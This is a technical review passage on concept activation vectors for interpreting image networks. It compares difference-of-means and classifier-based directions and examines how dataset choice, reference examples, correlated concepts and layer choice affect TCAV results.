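A CAV is faithful if it points in the direction the activation moves when someone adds only the concept to a picture. In experiments where researchers inserted the concept themselves, and so knew the true direction, difference-of-means CAVs were closer to it than classifier CAVs. Difference-of-means CAVs can lose this advantage when a second concept often appears with the first.

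### Adversarial CAV, an early attempt

Early work on robustness kept the classifier and tried to improve its boundary. *Adversarial TCAV* (Soni et al., 2020) measures the quality of a CAV by its recall, the share of pictures containing the concept that the linear classifier recognizes. With "fins" as the concept, a classifier on the image network VGG16 recognized only 18.35% of the pictures of tiger sharks and great white sharks. The paper's Adversarial CAV method perturbs the training examples to make them harder to classify, so a boundary that still separates them has to leave a wider margin between the fins and the random pictures. This raised recall to 76.83%.

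Recall also depended heavily on the random examples. For cat pictures and the concept "tail", it ranged from 18% to 86% across random seeds, which redraw the random examples but keep the same trained network. The standard deviation was 20.85 percentage points. A separate modification, which generates the random examples with the Gram–Schmidt process and then averages the classifiers, cut this to 6.4 points. The Gram–Schmidt process removes from a vector any component that lies along other given vectors.

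The gains in recall don't show that Adversarial CAV points closer to the concept, though. A linear classifier consists of a vector and a threshold, and lowering the threshold until the classifier labels every picture as containing fins raises recall to 100% without changing the vector's direction.

Later researchers changed the fitting objective instead of widening the margin. Aslam and colleagues use SignalCAV because it is more robust to noise and to differences in scale between neurons. With two labels, SignalCAV is the difference between the two class means, which Schnoor and colleagues also use for α-TCAV.

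### Why a classifier's weights can point away from the concept

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) argues against classifier CAVs. A classifier predicts the label from the activation, so its weights reflect whatever helps with that prediction, including signals unrelated to the concept.

Let $A$ be a matrix with one row of activations per example, and $t$ the list of concept labels. Ridge regression, one of the classifiers they consider, solves

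$$\min_{v,\,b}\ \|t - Av - \mathbf{1}b\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, $b$ is an intercept and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on long vectors. Pahde and colleagues turn the regression around and predict the activations from the label:

$$\min_{v,\,b}\ \|A - t v^\top - \mathbf{1}b^\top\|_F$$

The intercept is now a vector, with one entry per neuron, and the subscript *F* means that the norm is taken over all entries of the matrix. This amounts to a separate simple regression for each neuron, which has a closed solution:

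$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\, n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - \bar a)(t_i - \bar t)$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ are averages over all *n* examples and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. Each entry of this vector, the pattern-CAV, is the covariance of one neuron with the label, divided by $\sigma_t^2$. A neuron unrelated to the label gets a weight near zero, but a classifier may give the same neuron a large weight because it can use that neuron to cancel noise in another.

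Suppose that neuron 1 responds to stripes and to brightness, while neuron 2 responds only to brightness. The striped pictures are no brighter on average than the reference pictures, so the mean difference is $\delta = (1, 0)$. Within each group, both neurons have variance 1, and their shared response to brightness gives them a correlation of 0.8. An unpenalized least-squares classifier then points along

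$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), is 39 degrees away from the true direction, (1, 0), but it separates the two groups better. The groups are one standard deviation apart along (1, 0) and 1.67 standard deviations apart along (1, −0.8), because much of the variation in brightness cancels out. With normally distributed activations and groups of equal size, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

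But adding stripes to a picture doesn't lower the activation of neuron 2. If a class's logit depends only on brightness, with gradient (0, 1), stripes have no effect on it, and the difference-of-means CAV correctly gives a sensitivity of zero. The classifier CAV gives a negative sensitivity for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0 and an analyst would conclude that stripes lower the logit.

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier, when they tried to read brain maps from the weights of decoders. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance of the measured signals. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses their formula to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions. In the two-neuron example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by Σ gives (0.36, 0), which points in the concept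 direction again. Using the covariance of all examples together, as the formula prescribes, changes only the vector's length.

Differences in scale cause a similar error. If two uncorrelated neurons have equal noise and a mean difference of (1, 1), the classifier also points along (1, 1). If the first neuron's activations, including the noise, become ten times as large, the concept direction becomes (10, 1). A tenth of the old weight on that neuron then gives the same predictions, so the classifier's vector becomes (0.1, 1), which is 79 degrees from the concept direction. Pahde and colleagues prove this inverse scaling for unpenalized logistic regression. Rescaling the activations before fitting helps, but they note that users of CAVs commonly skip this step.

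The classifier's direction is still the better one for detecting whether a concept is present, and Pahde and colleagues recommend it for concept bottleneck models, which first score an input on a list of concepts and then classify it from those scores. Some methods need both directions. One is LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts, which *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compares with four other estimators. With a single two-valued label, LEACE reduces to measuring the concept along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and subtracting it along $\delta$.

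### Tests with a known direction

To measure faithfulness, Pahde and colleagues built three datasets in which they controlled the concept:

- In a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- In 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, used to estimate bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group.
- They generated synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so a network could only classify the birds by the defining part.

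They then made pairs of images with and without the concept. For the birds, they swapped the defining part for a random one. The difference between the two activations in a pair is the true direction for that image. The alignment of a CAV is its average cosine similarity with these differences. The true direction varies from image to image, so even the best single vector has an alignment below 1.

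In VGG16, the pattern-CAV had significantly higher alignment than the support vector machine CAV at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The researchers found the same trade-off in other convolutional networks and with three other classifiers (lasso, ridge and logistic regression). Rescaling the activations improved the classifiers' alignment, but it remained lower than the pattern-CAV's.

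The design of the test favours difference of means. When an experimenter chooses at random which images get a timestamp, the two groups differ on average only in the timestamp. The difference between their means then estimates the average of the shifts that define the true direction, so it is unsurprising that the pattern-CAV won. It is more informative that the classifiers fell short at every layer, even with a concept as distinct as a printed timestamp.

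Pahde and colleagues also put images without a timestamp into the concept set. The classifier CAVs got worse quickly, while the pattern-CAV stayed close to the true direction. The pattern-CAV changed little because, if a random 20% of the concept examples lack the concept, the expected mean difference is 80% as long but points the same way.

### Effects on TCAV scores and shortcut removal

The synthetic birds also provide a check on TCAV, because the networks have to use the defining part. Pahde and colleagues report how far the TCAV score is from 0.5, a distance of at most 0.5. At the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-CAV reached this maximum for all ten classes, but the classifier CAVs did not. In ResNet-18, every method reached it. A TCAV score of 0 would also give the maximum, because the measure ignores the sign, but maps of the sensitivity within each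 image show that the pattern-CAV's effect was positive and located at the right body part. The classifier CAVs' maps were noisy, and in some VGG16 images the negative noise outweighed the positive signal from the wing.

Neither of the usual checks would have revealed the problem, because most classifiers were more than 90% accurate on new images and nearly all TCAV scores passed a t-test over 500 redraws.

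A CAV can also help to remove a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The method that Pahde and colleagues used, RR-ClArC, trains the network further with an added penalty on its squared sensitivity along the CAV:

$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \left(\nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v\right)^2$$

If *v* points in the wrong direction, the penalty suppresses something else and leaves the shortcut in place. The table gives the accuracy of the corrected networks on test images that all contain the timestamp or the added brightness.

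| Network | Shortcut | No correction | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 28% | 37% | 36% | 69% |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 50% | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet-50 | Timestamp | 51% | 69% | 68% | 71% |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness | 48% | 55% | 55% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55% | 67% | 65% | 72% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
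| Vision Transformer | Timestamp | 67% | 72% | 61% | 73% |
| Vision Transformer | Brightness | 38% | 62% | 48% | 61% |

The gain from the pattern-CAV is large for timestamps in VGG16. It cut the share of the network's decision that a heatmap method attributed to the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while the support vector machine cut it only to 55%. Accuracy on clean images dropped only from 82% to 80%. In the other networks, the pattern-CAV beat the better classifier by at most five points, and in the Vision Transformer it was about level with logistic regression.

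The advantage was also small for a real artefact, the band-aids that appear in some of the skin photographs. All methods were within three points of one another, probably because the band-aids had little effect on most of these networks. In an earlier version of the paper, the pattern-CAV did clearly worse than logistic regression on ResNet-18 with the brightness shortcut, at 67% against 74%. With the timestamp, the pattern-CAV did better, at 73% against 60%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. A more faithful direction therefore usually helps with shortcut removal, but how much it helps depends heavily on the network.

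### FastCAV gives the same direction

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to compute CAVs faster. It subtracts the average activation of all examples from the average activation of the concept examples, then scales the result to length 1. This is another form of the pattern-CAV.

Let *p* be the share of examples that show the concept, and write $\bar a_+$ and $\bar a_-$ for the average activations with and without it. The average of all examples is $\bar a = p\,\bar a_+ + (1-p)\,\bar a_-$, so FastCAV points along

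$$\bar a_+ - \bar a = (1-p)(\bar a_+ - \bar a_-)$$

For the pattern-CAV, let the labels be 1 and 0. Then $\bar t = p$ and $\sigma_t^2 = p(1-p)$. In the sum over all examples, those with the concept contribute $p(1-p)(\bar a_+ - \bar a)$ and those without it contribute $-p(1-p)(\bar a_- - \bar a)$, after division by *n*. Together,

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{p(1-p)(\bar a_+ - \bar a_-)}{p(1-p)} = \bar a_+ - \bar a_-$$

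The two vectors differ only in length, whatever the sizes of the two sets. With labels of +1 and −1, the pattern-CAV is half as long.

FastCAV is quick because it only computes two averages. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that it is on average 46.4 times as fast as a support vector machine, and up to 63.6 times. In EVA-02-L/14, a large image model with more than a million numbers in the activation before its final layer, one CAV took 6 seconds instead of 252. For RegNetY, the support vector machines for all layers would have taken more than four days, so the researchers stopped them. FastCAV's speed made it feasible to compute CAVs against 100 random sets after every epoch of a ResNet-50's training.

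Pahde and colleagues recommend the vector because it differs from the classifier's direction, while Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend the same vector because it is similar to that direction. Their data don't conflict. Across seven networks, the average cosine similarity between FastCAV and the support vector machine CAV was between 0.81 and 0.90. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this high, which it is for vectors with hundreds of thousands of entries, but it corresponds to angles of about 26 to 36 degrees. The classifier in the two-neuron example got the influence of stripes wrong, and its cosine similarity with the true direction is only slightly lower, at 0.78.

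The vectors are this similar partly because Schmalwasser and colleagues used so few examples, 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones. A support vector machine builds its vector as a weighted sum of the examples on or inside its margin, and in such high-dimensional spaces most of the examples are there. In ResNet-50, the sum included 77% of the concept pictures and 98% of the random ones. If every example had the same weight, the result would be exactly the difference of means.

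Small samples also make classifier accuracy a weak check on direction. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts because the activations had far more dimensions than there were examples. Many directions can separate such data without error. Accuracy on new pictures is more informative. Pahde and colleagues found that classifiers separate better, but FastCAV and the support vector machine were about equally accurate on new pictures, probably because 120 pictures are too few to learn which signals to cancel. Linear discriminant analysis, which explicitly estimates the covariance, did worse than FastCAV in seven of eight networks.

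FastCAV vectors were more alike than those from support vector machines when Schmalwasser and colleagues redrew the random pictures. The average cosine similarity was 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV, depending on the network, and 0.22 to 0.45 for support vector machines. In a smaller comparison, it was 0.75 to 0.91 for FastCAV and 0.59 to 0.70 for logistic regression. Part of this similarity comes from the concept pictures, which stay the same in every redraw.

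Difference of means sometimes fails badly. In one layer of a Vision Transformer, a support vector machine recognized a concept with 95% accuracy, while FastCAV, which uses difference of means, reached only 55%. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the two averages are close together compared with the spread of the examples. The two methods differed in accuracy by more than 25 points for 2.8% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in almost two thirds of those cases. An analyst who uses difference of means should still check the vector's accuracy on new examples, since a value near 50% suggests that the vector may be mostly noise.

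### When a second concept comes along

Difference of means picks up any signal that isn't equally common in both sets. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of "beard" and "necktie" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Both appear mostly in pictures of men, so their CAVs are similar.

Suppose that a beard moves the activation by (1, 0) and a necktie moves it by (0, 1). If 80% of the people with beards wear neckties, and 30% of those without, the mean difference for "beard" is

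$$(1, 0) + (0.8 - 0.3)\,(0, 1) = (1,\ 0.5)$$

This is 27 degrees off, and a larger sample from the same source won't correct it.

Here the classifier can give a more faithful direction. Neckties have an average variance of 0.185 within each group, which makes the second neuron a less reliable guide to beards. If both neurons also have noise with variance 0.1, the least-squares classifier points along (1/0.1, 0.5/0.285), or about (10, 1.75), which is 10 degrees off. Discounting distracting signals makes the classifier's direction more accurate here, although it had the opposite effect in the stripes example.

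The classifier's advantage depends on the two concepts' directions being at right angles. If a necktie moves the activation by (0.6, 0.8) instead, the mean difference is (1.3, 0.4), which is 17 degrees off. As the noise shrinks, the classifier's direction turns until it is at right angles to the necktie direction, which leaves it 37 degrees off on the other side. If everyone with a beard wears a necktie and nobody else does, no method can tell the two concepts apart from these pictures.

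The experiments by Pahde and colleagues don't test for this failure, since they inserted the concepts themselves and randomized the other parts of the birds. They leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work. When the second concept is known and labelled, a simple remedy is to add it to the regression:

$$a_i \approx b + t_i^{\text{beard}}\, v_{\text{beard}} + t_i^{\text{necktie}}\, v_{\text{necktie}}$$

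In both necktie examples, this recovers (1, 0) for "beard" given enough data, because it compares people with and without beards separately among those who wear neckties and those who don't. The species-balanced direction that Schnoor and colleagues used for birds is based on the same idea. The method needs some pictures that show one concept without the other, and it can't correct for an unlabeled concept.

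*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* instead adjusts a set of existing CAVs by penalizing directions that aren't orthogonal, while trying to keep each CAV aligned with its concept. On CelebA and synthetic birds, the adjusted vectors were better at adding one concept to an image without adding others, and removing a concept did less damage to correlated ones. The penalty is justified if the network represents the concepts in orthogonal directions. If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), as in the second necktie example, making the CAVs orthogonal must move at least one of them away from its concept.

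## Does the vector depend on the dataset that defines the concept?

In the first necktie example, the CAV for "beard" was (1, 0.5) because neckties were more common among the people with beards. In a second collection, where 20% of the people with beards wear neckties and 30% of the others do, it is (1, −0.1), 32 degrees away. Wenkmann and Garreau found that CAVs from repeated samples of one pool get closer together as the number of examples grows. But two different pools lead to different vectors, and adding examples doesn't bring them together. When researchers used two photo collections to define the same concept in a real network, the two CAVs were almost at right angles.

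### Two photo collections, one network

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They computed its CAVs once from ADE20k (19,733 images) and once from Pascal (10,103 images), both part of the Broden collection. They picked 32 concepts that appear in at least 1% of the images and fitted logistic regression to the activations just before the output layer.

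The table gives the results for six of the concepts. The AUC is the chance, in per cent, that the classifier ranks a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it, so guessing would score 50 and a perfect classifier would score 100.

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6 | 93.0 | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2 | 92.1 | 0.253 |
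| Tree | 96.8 | 89.2 | 0.172 |
| Sky | 98.9 | 79.8 | 0.104 |
| Table | 93.4 | 93.5 | 0.060 |
| Sofa | 95.9 | 91.2 | −0.009 |
| Mean of all 32 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 0.087 |

The average cosine of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. The layer has 512 neurons, and random directions in a layer of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the average pair was slightly more alike than chance. Even the closest pair, for "ceiling", was 74 degrees apart. An analyst with only one of the datasets would have seen a high AUC and had no reason to suspect that the vector depended on the dataset.

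Some of this divergence may come from logistic regression, because the classifier learns to cancel different signals in different datasets. In the previous section's two-neuron example, the correlation between the neurons was 0.8 and the classifier pointed along (1, −0.8). If the correlation were −0.8, it would point along (1, 0.8). The cosine between those vectors is only 0.22, although stripes have the same effect in both datasets and a difference of means would give (1, 0) for both. Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't try difference of means, so the size of this contribution is unknown.

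They also report no cosine for two halves of the same dataset, which would show how much of the difference is sampling noise. When Schmalwasser and colleagues redrew the random pictures, their logistic regression CAVs had cosines of 0.59 to 0.70. They used different networks and kept the concept pictures the same, but the gap is so large that noise is unlikely to explain all of it.

A low cosine also doesn't prove that either vector is useless on the other dataset. A network can encode sofas in several ways at once, and two perpendicular vectors could each match a different encoding. Testing the ADE20k vector on Pascal's sofas would show whether it works there, but the table gives only each vector's AUC on its own dataset.

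Two other methods, neither of which uses CAVs, gave results that were similarly sensitive to the dataset. NetDissect labels a neuron with the concept whose image regions best match the places where the neuron is active. When Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the dataset, 69 of the 123 neurons in the scene classifier got a very different label, according to the full list in their appendix (the main text gives 60). Neuron 239, for example, was a "pool table" neuron with ADE20k and a "horse" neuron with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their labels, so the changes can't be explained by neurons that respond to several concepts. Many labels probably changed because one dataset has few or no pictures of the concept.

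The other method predicts the network's choice of scene from the concepts people marked in the image. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". For "corn field", the top five concepts with Pascal included "tire" and "dog".

Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The scenes differ too. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20k's show the whole bedroom.

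Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data and describe a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The new layer's predictions matched the original ones on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. For a bird classifier tested on images from the same collection as its training data, the figure was 89.3%. These figures are a rough ceiling for explanations built from a short list of concepts, which cannot be expected to do better than a layer with access to all the network's features.

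The CAV result comes from one network and one pair of datasets, because few large image collections have concept labels. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, repeated the swap and also found that the explanations changed. They propose a method that writes a class's logit as a weighted sum of concepts and shrinks the weight of any concept it can't measure reliably. In a simplified setting, the importance of concept *k* is

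$$\frac{u_k \cdot w}{u_k \cdot u_k + \lambda \sigma_k^2}$$

where $u_k$ is the average CAV, $\sigma_k^2$ is its variance, *w* is the direction that determines the logit and λ is a positive constant. Ordinary regression has no $\lambda\sigma_k^2$ term, so an uncertain vector gives an importance that scatters widely from one fit to the next. With the extra term, the importance of a concept that is rare or missing in the probe dataset falls towards zero. This would help with a concept that Pascal hardly contains. It offers less help with "sofa", which is common enough in both datasets but appears in different surroundings.

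### The reference examples are part of the definition

Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the concept examples and the reference examples together, but changing the references alone can be enough to turn the vector. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues write the expected difference-of-means CAV as

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_C - \mu_R$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_R$ are the average activations of all possible concept and reference examples. An analyst who switches to references with average $\mu_{R'}$ moves the vector by $\mu_R - \mu_{R'}$. That shift is the same for every concept. CAVs that share their references also share the term $-\mu_R$, and can look alike for that reason alone.

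Papers differ widely in the references they use. Kim and colleagues used random photographs. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues call the choice "rather arbitrary", and in one experiment they contrasted the concept "blue" with images of pure noise. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing heatmaps of concepts, uses images of other concepts. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) compared three references per concept in five language models and found that the effect of the reference depended on the model, so there may be no choice that is reliable in every setting.

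Suppose a skin-lesion network has a layer with two neurons. Streaks of any kind raise the first neuron's activation by 2. Regular streaks raise the second neuron's activation by 1, and irregular streaks lower it by 1. Lesions without streaks are then at (0, 0), lesions with regular streaks at (2, 1) and lesions with irregular streaks at (2, −1).

| Reference examples | CAV for "regular streaks" | CAV for "irregular streaks" | Cosine similarity |
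|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions without streaks | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 |
| A mixture: half without streaks, a quarter of each kind | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Lesions with the opposite kind of streak | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | −1 |

All of these vectors are valid, but they measure different things. The vector in the first row mostly measures whether there are streaks at all, and the one in the last row measures only whether the streaks are regular. A dermatologist who reads "irregular streaks" on a chart would probably assume the last meaning, since irregularity is the sign of melanoma.

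### The melanoma case

Nicolson and colleagues ran into this problem when they based an experiment on Yan and colleagues' (2023) use of CAVs in skin-cancer diagnosis. The original images aren't public, so Nicolson's team trained a ResNet-50 to recognize melanoma on another collection, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. Their concepts came from derm7pt, a dataset in which experts have labelled 12 clinical features such as regular and irregular streaks. The team also labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers by hand. These three additional concepts are unrelated to the disease, but a network might use them as a shortcut.

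Nicolson and colleagues used 70 images per concept and 30 draws of random references. With random references, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, where 50% is guessing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they instead took the references from images that experts had marked "absent" for the feature. The classifiers for corners, borders and rulers reached 80–90%, probably because these are easier to see. Random skin images may also work poorly as references because some of them show the clinical feature.

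The "absent" references gave higher accuracy, but with them, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures, and a zero or negative cosine with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random references. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the vectors for opposite concepts became alike because they shared a reference set, as in the first row of the streaks table.

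The TCAV scores looked much the same with either reference set, so they did not reveal the problem. For malignant lesions, the irregular and atypical features scored high, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. Nicolson and colleagues still trust neither set of clinical CAVs, because the vectors from random references barely detect the concept and those from "absent" references seem to represent something else. Medically plausible scores are therefore not enough reason to accept a CAV. A vector for "any streaks" could also score high for melanoma, and an analyst would wrongly report that the network had learned to recognize irregularity.

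The concept can also appear too often in one part of the example images. The CAV for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the image, which suggested that the examples had too many borders there. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the images horizontally and vertically and refitted the vectors. Accuracy rose and more of the TCAV scores became significant, but the vector still depended more on the top of the image, so part of the asymmetry seems to come from the network.

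### Forty-eight models and a score that hardly moved

A larger study of skin lesions seems to support the opposite conclusion. Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, conclude that changes of dataset mostly leave TCAV unaffected. They trained 16 network designs on each of three image collections (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK), for a total of 48 models. The collections come from different hospitals and differ in technical properties such as contrast and brightness. Classifiers trained on one such collection often do much worse on another.

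For each model, they fitted 20 CAVs for each of eight clinical concepts, with derm7pt as the concept dataset throughout. They then computed TCAV scores on the benign moles and the melanomas of all three collections. To summarize thousands of scores, they introduced the concept detection score. Some concepts should favour a class and others should count against it, so the score first turns them all the same way:

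$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{20\,n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{20} s_{c,r}, \qquad s_{c,r} = \begin{cases} T_{c,r} & \text{if concept } c \text{ indicates the class} \\ 1 - T_{c,r} & \text{if it indicates the other class} \end{cases}$$

Here $T_{c,r}$ is the TCAV score of concept *c* in run *r*, and *n* is the number of concepts in the group. Irregular streaks indicate melanoma, so a TCAV score of 0.2 for benign moles enters the average as 0.8. A score of 1 means that every concept shifts the model's prediction for every image in the direction a dermatologist would expect. Schwinghammer and colleagues compute a separate average for each combination of concept group (indicating melanoma or a benign mole) and image class, which gives four scores per model and collection.

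For models trained on the same collection, the median score changed by 0.022 on average, and by at most 0.054, when the scored images came from another collection. Individual models varied more. The largest gap between a single model's highest and lowest score was 0.238, for a model trained on HAM10000.

This result is compatible with the other two because the three experiments changed different things:

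| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Concept and reference images | Network, concept names, estimator | Average cosine of 0.087 |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Reference images | Network, concept images | Opposite concepts became alike |
| Schwinghammer and colleagues | Images whose sensitivity they scored | Network, CAVs | Average change in score of 0.022 |

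The researchers kept the CAVs for each of the 48 models fixed and changed the lesions they applied them to. The study therefore supports using a CAV on images from a new hospital, but it doesn't test whether another hospital's examples of streaks would give the same CAV. The training collection made a visible difference, as models trained on MSK had the lowest median scores throughout.

Averaging may also hide some changes. If one concept's TCAV score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and another's falls from 0.9 to 0.6, their average stays at 0.75 even though their ranking has reversed.

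The choice of layer probably also contributed to the stability. Schwinghammer and colleagues computed their CAVs directly after the last convolutional layer, near the end of the network. If the later layers were all linear, changing the images could not affect the score. The closer those layers are to linear, the less we can learn from a stable score about how well the network's concepts carry over to new images.

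### Altered example images

Unnoticed changes to a dataset can also affect how important a concept appears. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023), Brown and Kvinge made small changes to the pixels of the concept images without changing the network. These changes could make stripes look unimportant to the class "zebra", or corgis look important to the class "honeycomb".

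Slight changes to the concept pictures can move a CAV because it is computed from so few of them. Brown and Kvinge used 40 per concept, and they call this small set a single point of failure. Each picture contributes to the average activation of the concept set, so pushing all of them slightly in the same direction moves the average and therefore the vector. Adding more reference examples doesn't reduce this effect, because the concept examples are averaged separately.

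The standard significance test offers little protection either, because every run contains the same altered pictures. Brown and Kvinge repeated their measurements with 70 reference sets, and the effect persisted. Changes designed for one network also had some effect on others, so keeping a network secret doesn't fully protect its explanations.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues see a similar weakness in the references, which are supposed to be random, so analysts seldom examine them. The researchers leave a general study of robustness to later work.

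Random noise in the concept images changed the scores in Brown and Kvinge's experiments, as deliberate manipulation did. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) reports both effects for methods that label single neurons. Ordinary differences in image quality might therefore matter, for instance if the concept images come from a search engine and the reference images from a curated archive.

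Researchers tend to reuse the few concept datasets that exist. Both skin-lesion studies above took their concepts from derm7pt, so a flaw in it could affect both. Publishers of a concept dataset can help by releasing the exact files with checksums, the source of each image, every processing step and the reference images. However, a checksum only confirms that a copy matches the published version, which may itself be flawed. A stronger check is to collect a second small set of concept images independently and compare the two vectors and their scores.

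### What a probe dataset should control

A classifier trained on a probe dataset can be accurate without learning the concept, so its accuracy is not enough to judge the dataset. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to train a classifier for each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. For each concept, they then collected 50 false positives, which for "horse" were pictures without a horse that the classifier labelled as horse pictures. They trained a second classifier to separate these from ordinary pictures, so its training data contained no horses. On new images, the second classifiers correctly identified whether the concept was present 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the first. The average cosine between the two classifiers' vectors for a concept was 0.62.

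Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a typical CAV represents background. In their visualizations, the vector for "car" also responded to roads and vegetation, which supports this conclusion. The 0.62 probably overstates the problem, because they chose false positives that lay on the horse side of the first classifier's boundary and used the same ordinary pictures for both classifiers. Some false positives may also contain things that resemble a horse, such as cows. Even so, a classifier trained without examples of the concept lost only seven points of accuracy, so high accuracy is a poor guarantee that a CAV represents its concept.

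The remedy is to choose references that differ from the concept examples in the concept and as little else as possible. For "horse", the references should include meadows, stables and riders, all without horses. Such examples are called hard negatives. The two sets should also match in camera, resolution and processing. Flipping or shifting the images helps when the concept tends to appear in one part of the image. If the concept has an opposite, as with regular and irregular streaks, the analyst has to decide whether to contrast it with its opposite or its absence, and name the vector accordingly.

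A concept has to be learnable from the network's activations, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts often are not. On a precision measure adjusted for how common each label is, the median Broden concept scored 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the median scene class. The top five concepts that one method used to explain "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were all harder to learn than "bathroom". Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they are meant to explain.

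Making a probe dataset resemble the training data can conflict with isolating the concept. If the network was trained on cars that were nearly always on roads, a representative sample of those pictures gives a vector for "car on a road". Pictures of cars in living rooms would separate the two, but may produce activations unlike any the network normally has. A workable compromise is to draw pictures with and without cars from images like the training data, but select them so that roads are equally common in both sets. This requires labels for roads as well as cars, and enough pictures of the rarer combinations.

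## Does a concept keep the same direction from layer to layer?

Even with the same set of pictures, the choice of layer can reverse the result. In a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on drawings of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next. Such a reversal could mean that the two layers represent the concept differently, but it can also happen when both represent it in the same way.

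### Comparing effects instead of angles

CAVs from two layers usually can't be compared by angle, because they lie in different spaces. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, a block in the third stage of ResNet-50 outputs 200,704 numbers and a block in the fourth stage outputs 100,352. Networks that add each block's output to its input are a partial exception, because neighbouring blocks keep roughly the same coordinates. Language models work this way, and *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports cosines of 0.88–0.90 between a concept's vectors at neighbouring layers.

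Nicolson and colleagues compare what the vectors do to the network instead. Let $f$ be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, so that it turns the earlier activation $a$ into the later activation $f(a)$. A vector $v_1$ at the earlier layer and a vector $v_2$ at the later one are layer-consistent if, for every input,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

Adding $v_1$ early then has exactly the same effect as adding $v_2$ late, and everything further up in the network responds identically.

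Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if $f$ has the form

$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b, \qquad g(a + v_1) = g(a)$$

where $M$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant and $g$ is periodic, which means that it repeats itself whenever the activation moves by $v_1$. Their proof differentiates the definition and integrates it again, but there is a shorter way to see it. Choose any matrix $M$ that turns $v_1$ into $v_2$, and let $g(a) = f(a) - Ma$. Moving by $v_1$ adds $v_2$ to $f(a)$ and also adds $v_2$ to $Ma$, so $g$ doesn't change.

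A network could in principle contain a periodic component whose period matches a CAV, but Nicolson and colleagues think this unlikely. If the same pair of directions has to work for shifts of every size, that component must be constant along $v_1$, so $f$ must be linear in that direction. $f$ can still be nonlinear in other directions. For example, with $a_2$ fixed, $a_1 + a_2^2$ rises by 1 whenever $a_1$ does, even though the function is curved along $a_2$.

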